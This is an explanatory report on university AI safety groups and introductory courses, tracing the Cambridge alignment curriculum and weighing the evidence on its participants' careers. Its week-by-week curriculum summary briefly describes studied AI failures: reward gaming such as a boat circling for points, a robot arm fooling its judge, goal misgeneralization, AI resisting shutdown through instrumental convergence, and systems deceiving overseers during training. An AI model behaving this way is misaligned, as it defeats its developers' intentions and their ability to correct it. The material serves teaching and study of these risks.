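# University AI Safety Groups and Introductory Courses as a Way into the Field

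## What introductory groups and courses do

AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Since 2021, many people have first learned about it through a student reading group, a free online course, or a part-time discussion course that student groups call an "intro fellowship". Students and recent graduates organize most campus programmes, and participants usually start with little or no knowledge of the field.

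The technical side of the field starts from the fact that developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour they can measure, which is only a stand-in for what they want. The system may then score well in ways nobody intended, or behave as its developers wish during training and differently afterwards. Work on this problem is called alignment. In its announcement *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship*, a student group at Northwestern University asked newcomers, "How do we make AI robustly serve human values?" The policy side deals with governments and companies, and covers questions such as how regulators can test a new system for dangerous capabilities and how to keep powerful systems away from people who would misuse them.

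### Why advocates recruit, and why at universities

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, counts a few dozen people working full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. It argues that this is still too few because the AI industry's funding and staff are growing faster, and that a person can achieve more by recruiting others than by working alone. It also holds that the best people in the field are far more productive than their peers. Safety organizations cannot match the salaries at AI companies, so they have to persuade such people to join.

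The shortage is uneven, however. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Zurek (2026) reviewed about three years of published material on hiring and found a steady supply of young technical researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. Organizations also struggle to hire experienced managers and people to run programmes. A course for undergraduates mostly adds to the supply of young researchers, so the case for it depends on finding a few exceptional people or on beginners moving quickly into the scarcer roles. Zurek sees student organizers as natural candidates for programme work, although most hope to become researchers.

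Recruiters go to universities because students have not yet settled on a career and can usually spare an evening a week, which people with full-time jobs rarely can. Students are also easy to reach, since one message to a mailing list can cover a whole computer science department. One objection is that powerful AI may arrive before an undergraduate has learned enough to help. Kairos (2026), an organization that supports student groups, once expected the strongest people in its programmes to need one to three years before they did useful work, and now expects five to nine months. That estimate covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, roughly the top 10% of participants in its research programme and the top 30% of the student organizers it supports, so it does not show how long an average newcomer takes.

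### Four kinds of programme

Much of the confusion about these programmes comes from the word "fellowship", which student groups and research organizations use for very different things.

An open reading group is the loosest format. Anyone may come to any meeting to discuss a paper or an essay, and the group has no fixed end date. People come and go, and often nobody records who attends.

An intro fellowship is a part-time discussion course for newcomers that a student group runs over several weeks. It has an application form and a syllabus. Participants are usually unpaid, though groups often provide dinner. Northwestern's fellowship lasted six weeks in spring 2025, and the one described on MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* page lasts eight. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a 2024 guide that collects the views of organizers from 13 groups, tentatively recommends about seven.

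An online cohort course holds the same kind of discussion over video calls and can admit people anywhere, including those who left university long ago. A cohort is a small group that meets weekly throughout a course, though the word can also mean everyone in one round. The best-known example is AGI Safety Fundamentals, which began in Cambridge in 2021 and which BlueDot Impact now runs under other names. Student groups also offer online versions. In *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, Harvard's AISST advertised two formats for summer 2025. The in-person meetings lasted two hours, with a meal and all reading done during the meeting, while the online meetings lasted one hour and required about an hour of reading beforehand.

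A research fellowship is a selective, mentored programme in which participants carry out their own project. People often apply to one after an introductory course. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a nonprofit near Harvard, offered a typical one in 2026. According to the listing *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*, fellows received $10,000 for nine weeks, weekday meals, supervision from established researchers and, if they came from elsewhere, free housing. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, by Zurek's count. The term "fellow" can refer to a student who attended eight discussions with dinner as well as to a paid researcher chosen from thousands of applicants.

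### One semester in an intro fellowship

The University of Virginia's AI safety group, VAISI, held an interest meeting with a free dinner on August 26, 2026, and took applications until September 6 for two fellowships, one on AI safety in general and one on policy. Such applications are short but take some effort. Northwestern's took about 20 minutes. *AI Safety University Organizing* reports that organizers favoured a form that takes at least 15 minutes, because it discourages people who would probably leave partway through.

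The organizers then sort admitted applicants into cohorts. CAIAC's *Policy Fellowship* at Columbia University groups them by the free hours they list on the application form, and some groups also separate students who know machine learning from those who do not. In the format that spread from Cambridge, each cohort has four to six participants and a facilitator who leads the discussions. Facilitators are often past participants, not experts, and they work from a written guide. Each week, participants spend about two and a half hours on readings and exercises, then an hour and a half discussing them with their cohort.

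The topics start with the problem and move on to possible responses. The spring 2026 curriculum of MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* opened with self-paced material on how neural networks learn, followed by trends in AI capabilities and then how a system's goals can differ from what its designers intended. Later weeks covered technical remedies and policy.

Homework has been the weak point of this format. According to *AI Safety University Organizing*, many participants do not read carefully at home. At a workshop in August 2024, organizers voted nine to two in favour of reading during the meeting. Some organizers print the texts so that laptops stay shut. An organizer from the University of Buenos Aires, commenting on the guide, said that most participants there did the reading but almost no one did the exercises. That group now splits at the start of each session, and those who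 have finished the material go straight to open questions while the others hear a short summary.

The in-person fellowships at MIT and Harvard no longer assign work outside meetings. Harvard's takes two hours a week, half of what the Cambridge format required. Someone who completed an intro fellowship in 2022 may therefore have studied much more than someone who completed one in 2026, which complicates comparisons across years and groups.

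Options after the introductory course vary by campus. At MIT, people who have finished it can apply to join MIT AI Alignment, which gives members a desk, computing resources and weekly research discussions. It also runs weekend retreats with the Harvard group and, between semesters, an intensive programming course for students who know Python and some linear algebra. Students elsewhere might seek one-to-one career advice or join SPAR, a remote programme that pairs beginners with research mentors. Organizers generally preferred to send members to programmes like SPAR because research projects inside student groups had produced mixed results at best.

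A few students go on to jobs in AI safety. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Asya Bergal, 2026) describes Adam, who joined the Harvard group's reading course as an undergraduate and made most of his close friends there. At one of the group's retreats he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. He then applied to MATS, a well-known research fellowship, did his project at Redwood, took time off from university and stayed on as an employee. Bergal works for Coefficient Giving, the field's main funder, and collected such accounts from people whose work she already considered valuable. Adam's case shows that a reading course can lead to a job in the field, but it doesn't show how many of the students who take one end up with such a job.

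### The link with effective altruism

Many early AI safety groups grew out of effective altruism groups. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways to do good, and its student groups discuss global poverty, animal welfare and threats to humanity's survival. As more members came to see AI as the most pressing of those threats, organizers added AI safety reading groups. The movement's Cambridge branch produced the first online course.

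Separating AI safety groups from effective altruism had practical advantages. The phrase "effective altruism" doesn't bring computers to mind for most computer science students, and a person can worry about AI without sharing the movement's moral outlook. Organizers in *AI Safety University Organizing* reported that some students interested in AI safety stayed away because of the connection, while some effective altruists stayed away for the opposite reason. They also worried about the movement's reputation, which suffered badly when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in late 2022.

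Organizers still disagree about how far AI safety groups should separate from effective altruism groups. At the 2024 workshop, most opposed sharing social events with the campus effective altruism club, but they did not agree that groups should actively keep their distance. Some valued the motivation the movement gives its members, and some AI safety groups shared organizers with effective altruism groups. *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS*, an essay written when the first successful AI safety groups were about a year old, is more cautious about separating. Those groups had unusually committed leaders, generous resources and places at top universities, and nobody knew whether they would outlast their founders. Effective altruism groups had already shown that they could last, and they were a good place to find future organizers.

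The separation from effective altruism is still partial. In 2026 the movement's website advertised the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's research fellowship and listed closer engagement with effective altruism among the fellowship's benefits.

### How to read a reported outcome

Programmes tend to report the number or share of participants who now work in AI safety or say they plan to. How well this figure measures a programme's effect depends on whom the organizers selected, who dropped out, and what participants would have done otherwise.

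Students are selected before the first meeting, since only some open the invitation, fewer complete the form, and organizers then choose among those who do. At the 2024 workshop, nine organizers favoured accepting fewer than half of the applicants to intro fellowships, and two disagreed. Participants are therefore likely to be keener than the average student, whatever the course does. Research fellowships are even more selective. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but Zurek warns that such a prestigious programme may place people better than most others do. She adds that a programme that admits undecided people may see fewer of them stay in the field but has more room to change what they do. The programme with the higher success rate may therefore have made less difference.

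A group's reported success rate depends on whether it counts students who drop out. Suppose a group admits 40 students, 20 reach the final meeting, and 10 of those say they plan to work in the field. The group can truthfully report a rate of 50%, although the rate among everyone it admitted is 25%. The missing students also matter because a poor introduction can put people off, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. It adds that the most capable may be the easiest to discourage because they have good alternatives. 80,000 Hours believes this seldom happens, but concedes that people who never get involved are hard to survey.

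A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. An 80,000 Hours guide gives the example of BlueDot Impact. Of the 7,000 or more people it has reached, almost 1,000 now work full time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those 1,000 about 10% more likely to enter the field, then about 910 would have entered anyway and about 90 careers are due to BlueDot. The guide presents the 10% as a cautious assumption, not a measurement. At 1%, the courses would account for about 10 careers, and at 50%, more than 300. The figure of 1,000 is also uncertain, because the same guide puts the entire field at just over a thousand people in 2025, so it probably counts "AI safety roles" more broadly in one place than in the other.

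Kairos identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organizations after its programmes, and it attributes a large fraction of these outcomes mainly to its own work. It bases this on surveys of participants before and after the programmes, and on the fact that many of the 80 had not attended any other organization's programmes. This is better evidence than a count alone, but a person who met the field through Kairos might otherwise have met it through someone else. That has become more likely as AI risk has entered the news. Applications to SPAR, which Kairos runs, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. When people attend several programmes, each organizer can claim credit for the same career. For example, the Harvard group, the retreat and MATS could all count Adam as a success, although according to Bergal he had found the prospect of superintelligent AI frightening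 since he was young.

When a programme does change someone's career, the work that person would have done instead is lost. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should move to AI safety. It is harder to say what most undergraduates would have done otherwise. Some might have taken jobs making AI systems more powerful, though an introduction to AI safety can also encourage people to take such jobs.

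## The Cambridge course that became the standard curriculum

### From reading group to course

In 2020, the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. It was unclear whether people needed to know machine learning to attend. Many newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not come back, while experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas. Even the regulars had large gaps in their knowledge, because the papers did not build on one another.

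Learning alone was slow too. The usual advice was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to a researcher. Beginners could not easily tell an important essay from a half-finished idea. Researchers had little time for introductory conversations, and many beginners were too shy to ask for them.

In November 2020, Dewi Erwan of Cambridge's effective altruism group discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, a Cambridge PhD student who had worked on safety at the AI company DeepMind. Ngo offered to arrange the best readings into a curriculum that would prepare newcomers for the reading group. Beginners would learn the main ideas in a sensible order, alongside people with a similar background. Experienced members would no longer have to go back to the basics at every meeting. A weekly discussion would also give people a reason to finish the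 reading.

Erwan ran the programme. The first round, from January to March 2021, had ten participants, all leaders of AI safety groups around the world. The organizers hoped to train them as facilitators. Ngo led one cohort of five and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, led the other. Ngo then revised the curriculum substantially, and Erwan opened a second round to the public, expecting about 50 applications. More than 250 people applied, perhaps partly because many were stuck at home during the pandemic.

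Ngo reported about 150 participants and 25 facilitators in that summer's round, while Erwan's more detailed records show 168 people accepted and 28 facilitators. Erwan ranked participants by career stage and by how much they knew about machine learning and AI safety, and a scheduling program then searched for hours when people of similar rank were free. The website that collected their availability showed participants in India only one hour of each day, so Erwan had to enter their times by hand.

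About 120 of the 168 participants attended at least three-quarters of the discussions, although attendance in a few cohorts fell to zero. Large free online courses often have completion rates of around 20%, but most admit anyone, whereas the Cambridge organizers chose among applicants. Only 83 participants returned the feedback form. On average, they put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68%, up from 57.5% before the course. Erwan asked for both figures at the end because applicants might exaggerate their interest to get in, but this meant people had to recall how they felt months earlier. The starting figure is more informative than the rise because it shows that the typical respondent already leaned towards the field before the first meeting.

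### The first two weeks: machine learning and AGI

The curriculum changed with each round. In the archived version from late 2022, Ngo expects participants to know some basic statistics and mathematical notation but no machine learning. The first half explains why advanced AI might be dangerous, and the second half covers possible technical solutions.

An optional week 0 introduces machine learning. A neural network is a long chain of calculations with adjustable numbers, or weights, and training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. In reinforcement learning, the network chooses actions and a formula, the reward function, scores the results. In one exercise, participants work out what would happen without the "nonlinearity", a simple function that bends each artificial neuron's output. If a network multiplies its input *x* by one table of weights, W₁, and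 then multiplies the result by another, W₂, the output is W₂(W₁*x*), which equals (W₂W₁)*x*. Since W₂W₁ is itself a single table of weights, a network without the nonlinearity can do no more than an ordinary linear regression, however many layers it has.

Week 1 covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, including ones it was not trained on. The topic comes first because the rest of the course concerns systems that did not yet exist. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton argues that general methods using more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Ngo infers that people might build AGI while understanding very little about how it thinks. Another reading estimates how much computing power it would take to train a network as large as a human brain, and concludes that training one would probably become feasible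 within four decades. Ngo advised participants not to discuss dates too much, because most of the later material does not depend on them.

### Week 2 in full: how an AI could acquire the wrong goals

Week 2 has four core readings, which take about 90 minutes. Ngo allowed two hours of preparation, leaving half an hour for one exercise.

The first reading, *Specification gaming*, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, collects cases in which designers rewarded the wrong thing. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an AI earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle through the same few targets and never finished the race. Ngo calls this kind of failure "reward misspecification", or outer misalignment.

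In the second reading, Lauro Langosco and colleagues show that a system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. They trained an AI to collect a coin in a platform game, always placing the coin at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI usually ran past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles in the new levels, so its skills had carried over, but it had learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin. This is called "goal misgeneralization", or inner misalignment. Ngo's notes explain that it can happen because the reward function changes the AI's behaviour during training, but the AI does not use it while playing. Training can therefore instil any goal that happens to earn the same reward.

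In the third reading, a chapter from his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a misdirected AGI would be dangerous, unlike a misdirected game character. Whatever a system's final goal, it will usually have a better chance of achieving it if it survives, keeps the same goal and gains resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and it implies that even an AGI with a seemingly trivial goal might try to stop people from switching it off. The last reading, Ngo's own paper *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, considers how all these problems could arise together in large neural networks.

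Participants then choose one of three exercises. In one, they explain why Krakovna's examples are not cases of goal misgeneralization and design an experiment that would produce a real case. The boat earned a high score for circling even during training, so the fault lay in the reward. For the experiment, a participant might train a simulated robot to deliver parcels to an office that always has a red door, then move the red door to a different office. If the robot drove straight to the red door, its navigation skills would have generalized but its goal would not. Aimless wandering would only show that the robot could not cope with the change. The other two exercises are to explain how a language model could acquire a bad goal and to propose a test of whether a neural network is planning ahead.

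At the meeting, the facilitator can use a list of prompts. One is based on the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. Ngo asks whether this means what the person says, what they think, or what they would think if they reflected for much longer. Another prompt is about how far humans are misaligned with evolution, which selected people for having offspring. Reynolds, in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, gives the example of people who choose not to have children.

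The discussion question that tests the week's argument most directly is whether an AGI that cared only about the near future would still seek power. Bostrom's reasoning works best for a system with long-term goals, since the benefits of survival and resources take time to appear. If developers could build very capable systems without such goals, the inference from a circling boat to a dangerous AGI would be much weaker. A related question is when it is useful to say that a chess program "has the goal" of winning.

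### From threats to possible solutions

Week 3 covers how misaligned AGI could lead to catastrophe. One reading describes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Christiano's *What failure looks like* offers two other scenarios. In one, society relies more and more on systems that pursue easily measured targets, and gradually loses control over its future. In the other, some systems learn to seek influence and behave well until people can no longer stop them. Another reading argues that misaligned systems might deceive people during training. This matters for every later week, because a deceptive system could pass the same tests as a safe one. The week ends with Christiano's overview of possible solutions, which provides the structure for the next two weeks.

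Week 4 covers ways of learning from people. In behavioural cloning, an AI imitates human demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the AI's behaviour, a second model often learns to predict their judgements, and the AI trains to score well on those predictions. Ngo describes a trade-off between the two. Imitation gives an AI little incentive to misbehave, but makes it hard to surpass human ability. Human feedback can reward good solutions that nobody would have thought of, but it also rewards anything that fools the judge. Reynolds describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to grab a ball but instead moved between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to have succeeded.

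People also struggle to judge work that is too long or difficult for them, and week 5 covers ways to break it into smaller parts. OpenAI trained a model to summarize short passages of a book and then to summarize the summaries, which let people check each step without reading the whole book. Iterated amplification extends this idea. A person solves a hard problem with the help of several copies of an AI, a new AI learns to match the result, and the process repeats with the new AI as the helper. In debate, two AIs argue for different answers before a human judge, in the hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth. In experiments with human debaters, however, a dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that the honest one could not find the mistake. Participants try a simple version of the debate game during the meeting. Ngo notes that these methods had less experimental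 support than those of week 4, but that there were stronger reasons to think they would work on more powerful systems.

All these approaches depend on judging what an AI does or says. Week 6 covers interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network. Participants read about what individual neurons respond to, how researchers changed a fact stored in a language model, and how DeepMind's AlphaZero program came to represent human chess concepts. One exercise covers a problem with using these tools in training. If developers train a network to lose a trait they can detect, the trait may instead spread across the network in a form they cannot detect.

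Week 7 covers AI governance, career advice and agent foundations, which is mathematical research on how an AI reasons about and acts in a world that it is part of. Participants then spend at least ten hours over four weeks on a project, such as training a small neural network, writing a critique of a reading or looking for failures in a language model.

The 2021 feedback suggests that the meetings worked better than the independent work. Respondents gave the discussions an average of 7.8 out of 10, the projects 6.6 and the exercises 5.7. Many skipped the exercises because facilitators did not bring them up.

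### What changed in early 2023

For the round that began in February 2023, the Cambridge team ran the course through BlueDot Impact, a new nonprofit. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* still credits Ngo with the original design. The course still had eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project, but the middle of the curriculum changed considerably.

| Week | Late 2022 version | Early 2023 version |
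|---|---|---|
| 0 | Introduction to machine learning (optional) | Introduction to machine learning (optional) |
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | Artificial general intelligence |
| 2 | Goals and misalignment | Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence |
| 3 | Threat models and types of solutions | Goal misgeneralization |
| 4 | Learning from humans | Breaking tasks into parts |
| 5 | Breaking tasks into parts | Debate and other adversarial methods |
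| 6 | Interpretability | Interpretability |
| 7 | Agent foundations, governance and careers | Governance, or agent foundations as an alternative |

The main effect was to give difficult ideas more time. Participants in 2021 had often finished the course still confused about inner and outer alignment, iterated amplification and debate. In 2023, inner and outer misalignment had separate weeks, as did amplification and debate.

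The organizers removed the week on learning from humans and moved its readings to the weeks that covered the problems they addressed. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* puts human feedback right after the examples of misspecified rewards, so participants met the problem and a partial solution in the same week. Readings on AI-written critiques and on using one language model to find another's failures went into week 5, alongside debate. The organizers dropped the lecture on imitation learning. They also split up the week on threats, moving *What failure looks like* to the weeks on misalignment and the reading on an intelligence explosion to week 1.

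Several additions tied the course more closely to the language models of the time. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* includes two methods of prompting a model to solve a problem in steps, and an experiment in which people working with an unreliable chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. The 2021 participants had found some of the readings abstract, and the additions gave participants more experiments to discuss. One participant thought the course had become too specialized in places, because someone trying to judge the risk from AI probably doesn't need a whole week on adversarial methods.

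The emphasis changed most in the final week, when governance became the default topic and agent foundations became an alternative. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7* added readings on policy tools and on detecting large AI training runs by monitoring computer chips. Reynolds preferred governance but led a cohort that chose agent foundations.

### The governance course

The separate governance course began as a short substitute for the last three weeks of the 2021 programme, offered to cohorts interested in policy. The organizers then worked with governance researchers and a Stanford student initiative to develop a full curriculum, which they released that November.

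By the third quarter of 2023, the AI governance course lasted eight weeks, followed by a project. According to Reynolds's *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, it began with machine learning and the risks of advanced AI, then devoted most of its time to possible responses. Participants read about safety standards and tests for dangerous capabilities, then about limiting the spread of advanced AI and its chips. A week on international agreements included a proposal for checking whether countries were secretly training large models. The next week covered other proposals, including slowing AI development, and the last week gave career advice for people interested in the United States, Europe or China.

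### Why the course was easy to copy

An earlier project, RAISE, had tried to teach AI safety online and failed. It spent about two years creating its own course, first with volunteers and later with paid staff, and closed after two funders declined to support it further. In *RAISE post-mortem*, its founder, toonalfrink, compared RAISE with the Cambridge course and concluded that the main difference was the use of existing materials, rather than money or senior staff. Using these materials let Ngo and Erwan concentrate on running the course. This is only one founder's judgement, and the Cambridge team also had a respected researcher to choose the readings.

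The same decision made the course easy for others to run. Ngo's document was public and linked to readings that were mostly free online. It listed how long each one took and provided exercises and discussion prompts, so a local organizer did not need to be an expert. Of the 28 original facilitators in 2021, 24 had neither a PhD nor professional experience in machine learning, and those who returned the feedback form had already read about two-thirds of the core readings. The facilitators' training was a one-hour workshop. Some participants later became facilitators, including Reynolds, who took the course in 2021 and led paid cohorts in 2022 and 2023.

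Other groups soon adapted the material. An undated *Technical AI Safety Reading List* credits the Cambridge syllabus and keeps many of its exercises, including one about the problems of training an AI to build a castle in Minecraft. In April 2023, teachers at the École normale supérieure in Paris used that year's version, and *AI Safety 101* summarizes one of their sessions. Many universities later built their own programmes on the curriculum. The MIT student group's *Week 2* still begins with *Specification gaming*, although most of its other core readings are newer.

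However, copies can go out of date. Ngo marked the late 2022 document as obsolete and directed readers to its replacement, but nobody can do that for every copy other groups have saved. For example, the adapted reading list has no separate week on interpretability, though Ngo's curriculum had one by late 2022.

Some people in the field opposed a public course from the start because they worried that it would draw attention to AGI and lead more people to build it. The organizers replied that most applicants wanted to work on safety, and that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made any extra publicity from the course insignificant. They acknowledged that these arguments did not satisfy everyone.

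### One community's framing

A standard reading list also gives thousands of newcomers the same account of the problem. In the late 2022 version, five of the eight weeks had a core reading by Ngo, and Christiano wrote or co-wrote several others. Many of the other authors worked at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had long warned about AGI. The core readings disagree about how a catastrophe might happen and which solutions are promising, but none argues at length that misaligned AI is unlikely to be dangerous.

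Some participants noticed this. One wrote in the 2021 feedback that the AI safety community was too insular and needed more contact with other disciplines. Of those who returned the form, 42% became more concerned about AI risk during the course and 5% became less concerned. Either good arguments or a one-sided reading list could produce this result, and the survey doesn't show which did.

The organizers were aware of the problem. After the 2021 round, Erwan asked whether a separate programme should weigh the arguments for and against treating AI safety as important. Erwan also wanted participants to form their own views about which global problems mattered most rather than defer to a supposed consensus among effective altruists. The organizers later argued that any curriculum has to frame its field somehow, and that a public one at least gives critics something specific to challenge.

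Ngo gave a similar warning in a more advanced curriculum for people who had finished the first. Ngo wrote that alignment research is often speculative because it concerns systems that do not exist yet, so readers should not assume that experts agree on the value of any research direction. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks the course promotes particular techniques, but a weaker one to someone who doubts that the problem is real, since the warning is about which solutions might work.

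Ngo did respond to a more specific criticism. The early course had included a required essay on whether people would build AI systems with goals at all. A participant from the first round wrote that the course had introduced them to the idea that AGI might not pursue goals. When Ngo made that essay optional in late 2021, the same participant pointed out that the remaining core readings for week 2 were based on the assumption that AGI would have goals. Ngo agreed and added part of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, which examines why AI systems with goals might arise. By late 2022, Carlsmith's report was optional too, and Ngo's own paper was among the core readings. The question remained in the discussion prompts about chess programs and short-sighted AGI, but a cohort would discuss it only if the facilitator chose those prompts.

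## What became of the 2022 course's participants

The Cambridge team ran the course again from January to March 2022, still with Richard Ngo's curriculum. In the call for applications, *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), Ngo invited anyone to apply but expected the course to be most useful to people with a technical background, such as mathematics or computer science. The organizers received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people, and the course cost roughly £440 per student. In 2024 BlueDot Impact published a study of what those 342 people went on to do.

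### How BlueDot traced them

Staff estimated that 18 participants, or 5%, were already working on AI safety when they got their places. They based this on the application form, which had asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. They then checked LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs that each participant was doing work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. They concluded that 123 people were now working on AI safety roughly full time.

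The number of participants working on AI safety had risen by 105 since the start of the course. According to their applications, 85 of the 105 had already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, either because they intended to do something else or because they had not planned a career. BlueDot compared these 20 people's original plans with what they did next and with their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not be in the field without the course. For the 85, it claims only that the course helped them find useful roles sooner and do better in them.

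BlueDot gives the final share as 37%, but 123 of 342 is 36%, a difference of three or four people. Rounding doesn't account for this, since the exact figure is 35.96%, and the rounded shares for the 18, the 85 and the 20 also add up to 36%. BlueDot doesn't explain the difference. The published figure would be right if BlueDot had divided by a number between 329 and 336, perhaps after leaving out a few people who turned down their places, or if an earlier count had found 125 to 128 people. A timeline on BlueDot Impact's website lists 400 participants in 2022, which may be a round number or include facilitators.

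What BlueDot counted as working on AI safety matters more. Staff had to infer people's motives from public profiles, and job titles can be ambiguous. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a survey of people who had completed the MATS research fellowship, one respondent chose the category for work on AI capabilities but described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Pretraining is the first major stage of building a language model. Someone reading that person's profile could reasonably have classed the job as either safety or capabilities work.

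The size of the field also suggests that BlueDot's definition was broad. Rough counts of staff at AI safety organizations rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. BlueDot's 123 people, all from one round of one course, would be 11% of even the 2025 total. The staff counts leave out many academics and people at companies with a wider purpose, so BlueDot's figure is possible, but it probably includes many people they miss.

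Erwan also posted the study on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, under a title that described the 5% and the 37% as "having an impact". One reader liked the course but objected that people can have an impact in many ways without working on AI safety, and found the post too much like marketing to trust. Another had thought the two percentages came from different years' courses. Erwan changed the wording, and the post, *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), now refers to people "working on AI safety".

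### The cost of each new worker

At £440 each, 342 places cost about £150,000. The cost per person depends on which people the course gets credit for.

| People credited to the course | Number | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone working on AI safety in 2024 | 123 | £1,200 |
| Those added since the start of the course | 105 | £1,400 |
| Those who had shown no interest in such a career | 20 | £7,500 |
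| A bare majority of those 20 | 11 | £13,700 |

The last row is there because BlueDot gives two accounts of how many of the 20 are in the field because of the course. In the body of the study, it says it believes "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course, but in the conclusion it credits the course with all 20.

BlueDot does not list what the £440 per participant covers. Two staff members spent two weeks evaluating applications, and another person worked full-time for three months on logistics. The organizers also paid at least some facilitators, since Reynolds was offered paid work leading a cohort that year. At six participants per cohort, 342 people would fill 57 cohorts, at about £2,600 each. That could plausibly cover a facilitator's pay and a share of staff salaries.

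Participants also put in their own time. Reynolds puts the reading and discussion at about 30 hours, so 342 people would have spent about 10,000 hours on the course if they all finished. Valued at £15 an hour, that time adds another £150,000 to the cost. Many would also have needed further training before anyone hired them. The stipend for one nine-week research fellowship can be $10,000, about as much as BlueDot's total cost per redirected worker.

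AI Safety Camp, which places newcomers in small, mentored research teams for a few weeks, offers a rough comparison. In January 2024, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* put the camp's cost at $12,000 to $30,000 for each researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field. BlueDot's figure of £7,500, or roughly $10,000, is lower, but BlueDot counted anyone working roughly full time on AI safety, while Arb counted only people who had published research. BlueDot's cost per person should therefore be lower even if the two programmes were equally effective.

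### Would they have entered the field anyway?

Some of the people behind the rise from 18 to 123 would very likely have entered the field without the course, so the rise probably overstates the course's effect. Everyone in the study had applied for a course on AI alignment, and Jamie Bernardi, who ran the 2022 round with Erwan, later acknowledged that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic". The field was also growing quickly. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and by January 2024 there were many more jobs in AI safety and many more ways to hear about them.

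Arb's assessment shows how much checking people's backgrounds can change such a result. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin traced 101 people who had attended the camp and found 21 who published their first AI research afterwards. When they excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, 8 remained. Of the 24 people who answered their survey, 4 called the camp pivotal, and another 8 said it had nudged them but that they were already heading towards safety research. From these results, Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5% to 10% of participants became researchers because of the camp.

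BlueDot's 20 people are 6% of the 342, which is within Arb's range. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both estimates rely on someone's judgement of what a person would otherwise have done. Arb's independence was also limited, since the camp's organizers commissioned the work, and Holton and Yagudin disclosed that Arb's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp.

There are also reasons to doubt some of the 20. Someone with no career plan who applies for a course on AI alignment is undecided rather than uninterested. The alumni surveyed were telling BlueDot whether its own course had helped them, and BlueDot does not report how many replied. It also does not report how many of the 342 wanted a career in AI safety when they applied, so readers cannot compare how often those people and the undecided ended up in the field.

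Nobody knows how many of the 342 finished the course. BlueDot admits that it did not know who was attending or doing the reading in 2022, because facilitators mostly ignored the attendance form. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 retro* reports that 67% of participants in that later course came to the eighth session. At that rate, about 230 people would have stayed until late in the 2022 course. BlueDot calculates its success rate from all 342 offers, so the rate includes people who left. But it also counts someone who came to one meeting and found a safety job two years later as a success.

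BlueDot's staff searched the web and surveyed alumni for the 2024 count but relied on application materials for the 2022 count, so they may have missed more people in the earlier one. They also decided who counted as working on AI safety and whose career the course had changed, and they had an interest in a good result because the course was BlueDot's own.

Some errors would make BlueDot's estimate too low. Staff could have missed people with little presence online, and the 123 excludes anyone who worked on AI safety for only a few hours a week. Students still finishing a degree in January 2024 had not yet had a chance to take a job. BlueDot also counts none of the 85 as redirected, though some of them might have given up without the course, since many people with tentative plans never carry them out.

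Even when a course changes someone's career, the field may not gain a worker. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, a professional evaluator who is new to AI safety, points out that the employer might otherwise have hired someone equally good. She found no programme that had published evidence on this. None of the 17 programmes she examined, including BlueDot, had published a comparison with non-participants, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results.

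### Redirecting a career and accelerating one

BlueDot claims that the course redirected the careers of the 20, bringing them into AI safety when they would otherwise have done something else. It also claims that the course accelerated the careers of the 85, who were going to enter the field anyway, by getting them there sooner or better prepared. It doesn't estimate how much time the 85 gained.

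Both effects can be measured in years of work. If each of the 20 redirected people stays in the field for five years, the course added 100 years of work. If it also brought each of the 85 into the field six months early, it added about 43 more. The cost per redirected worker excludes those 43 years, which on these assumptions are almost a third of the benefit. The two effects would be equal if the 85 arrived about 14 months early on average.

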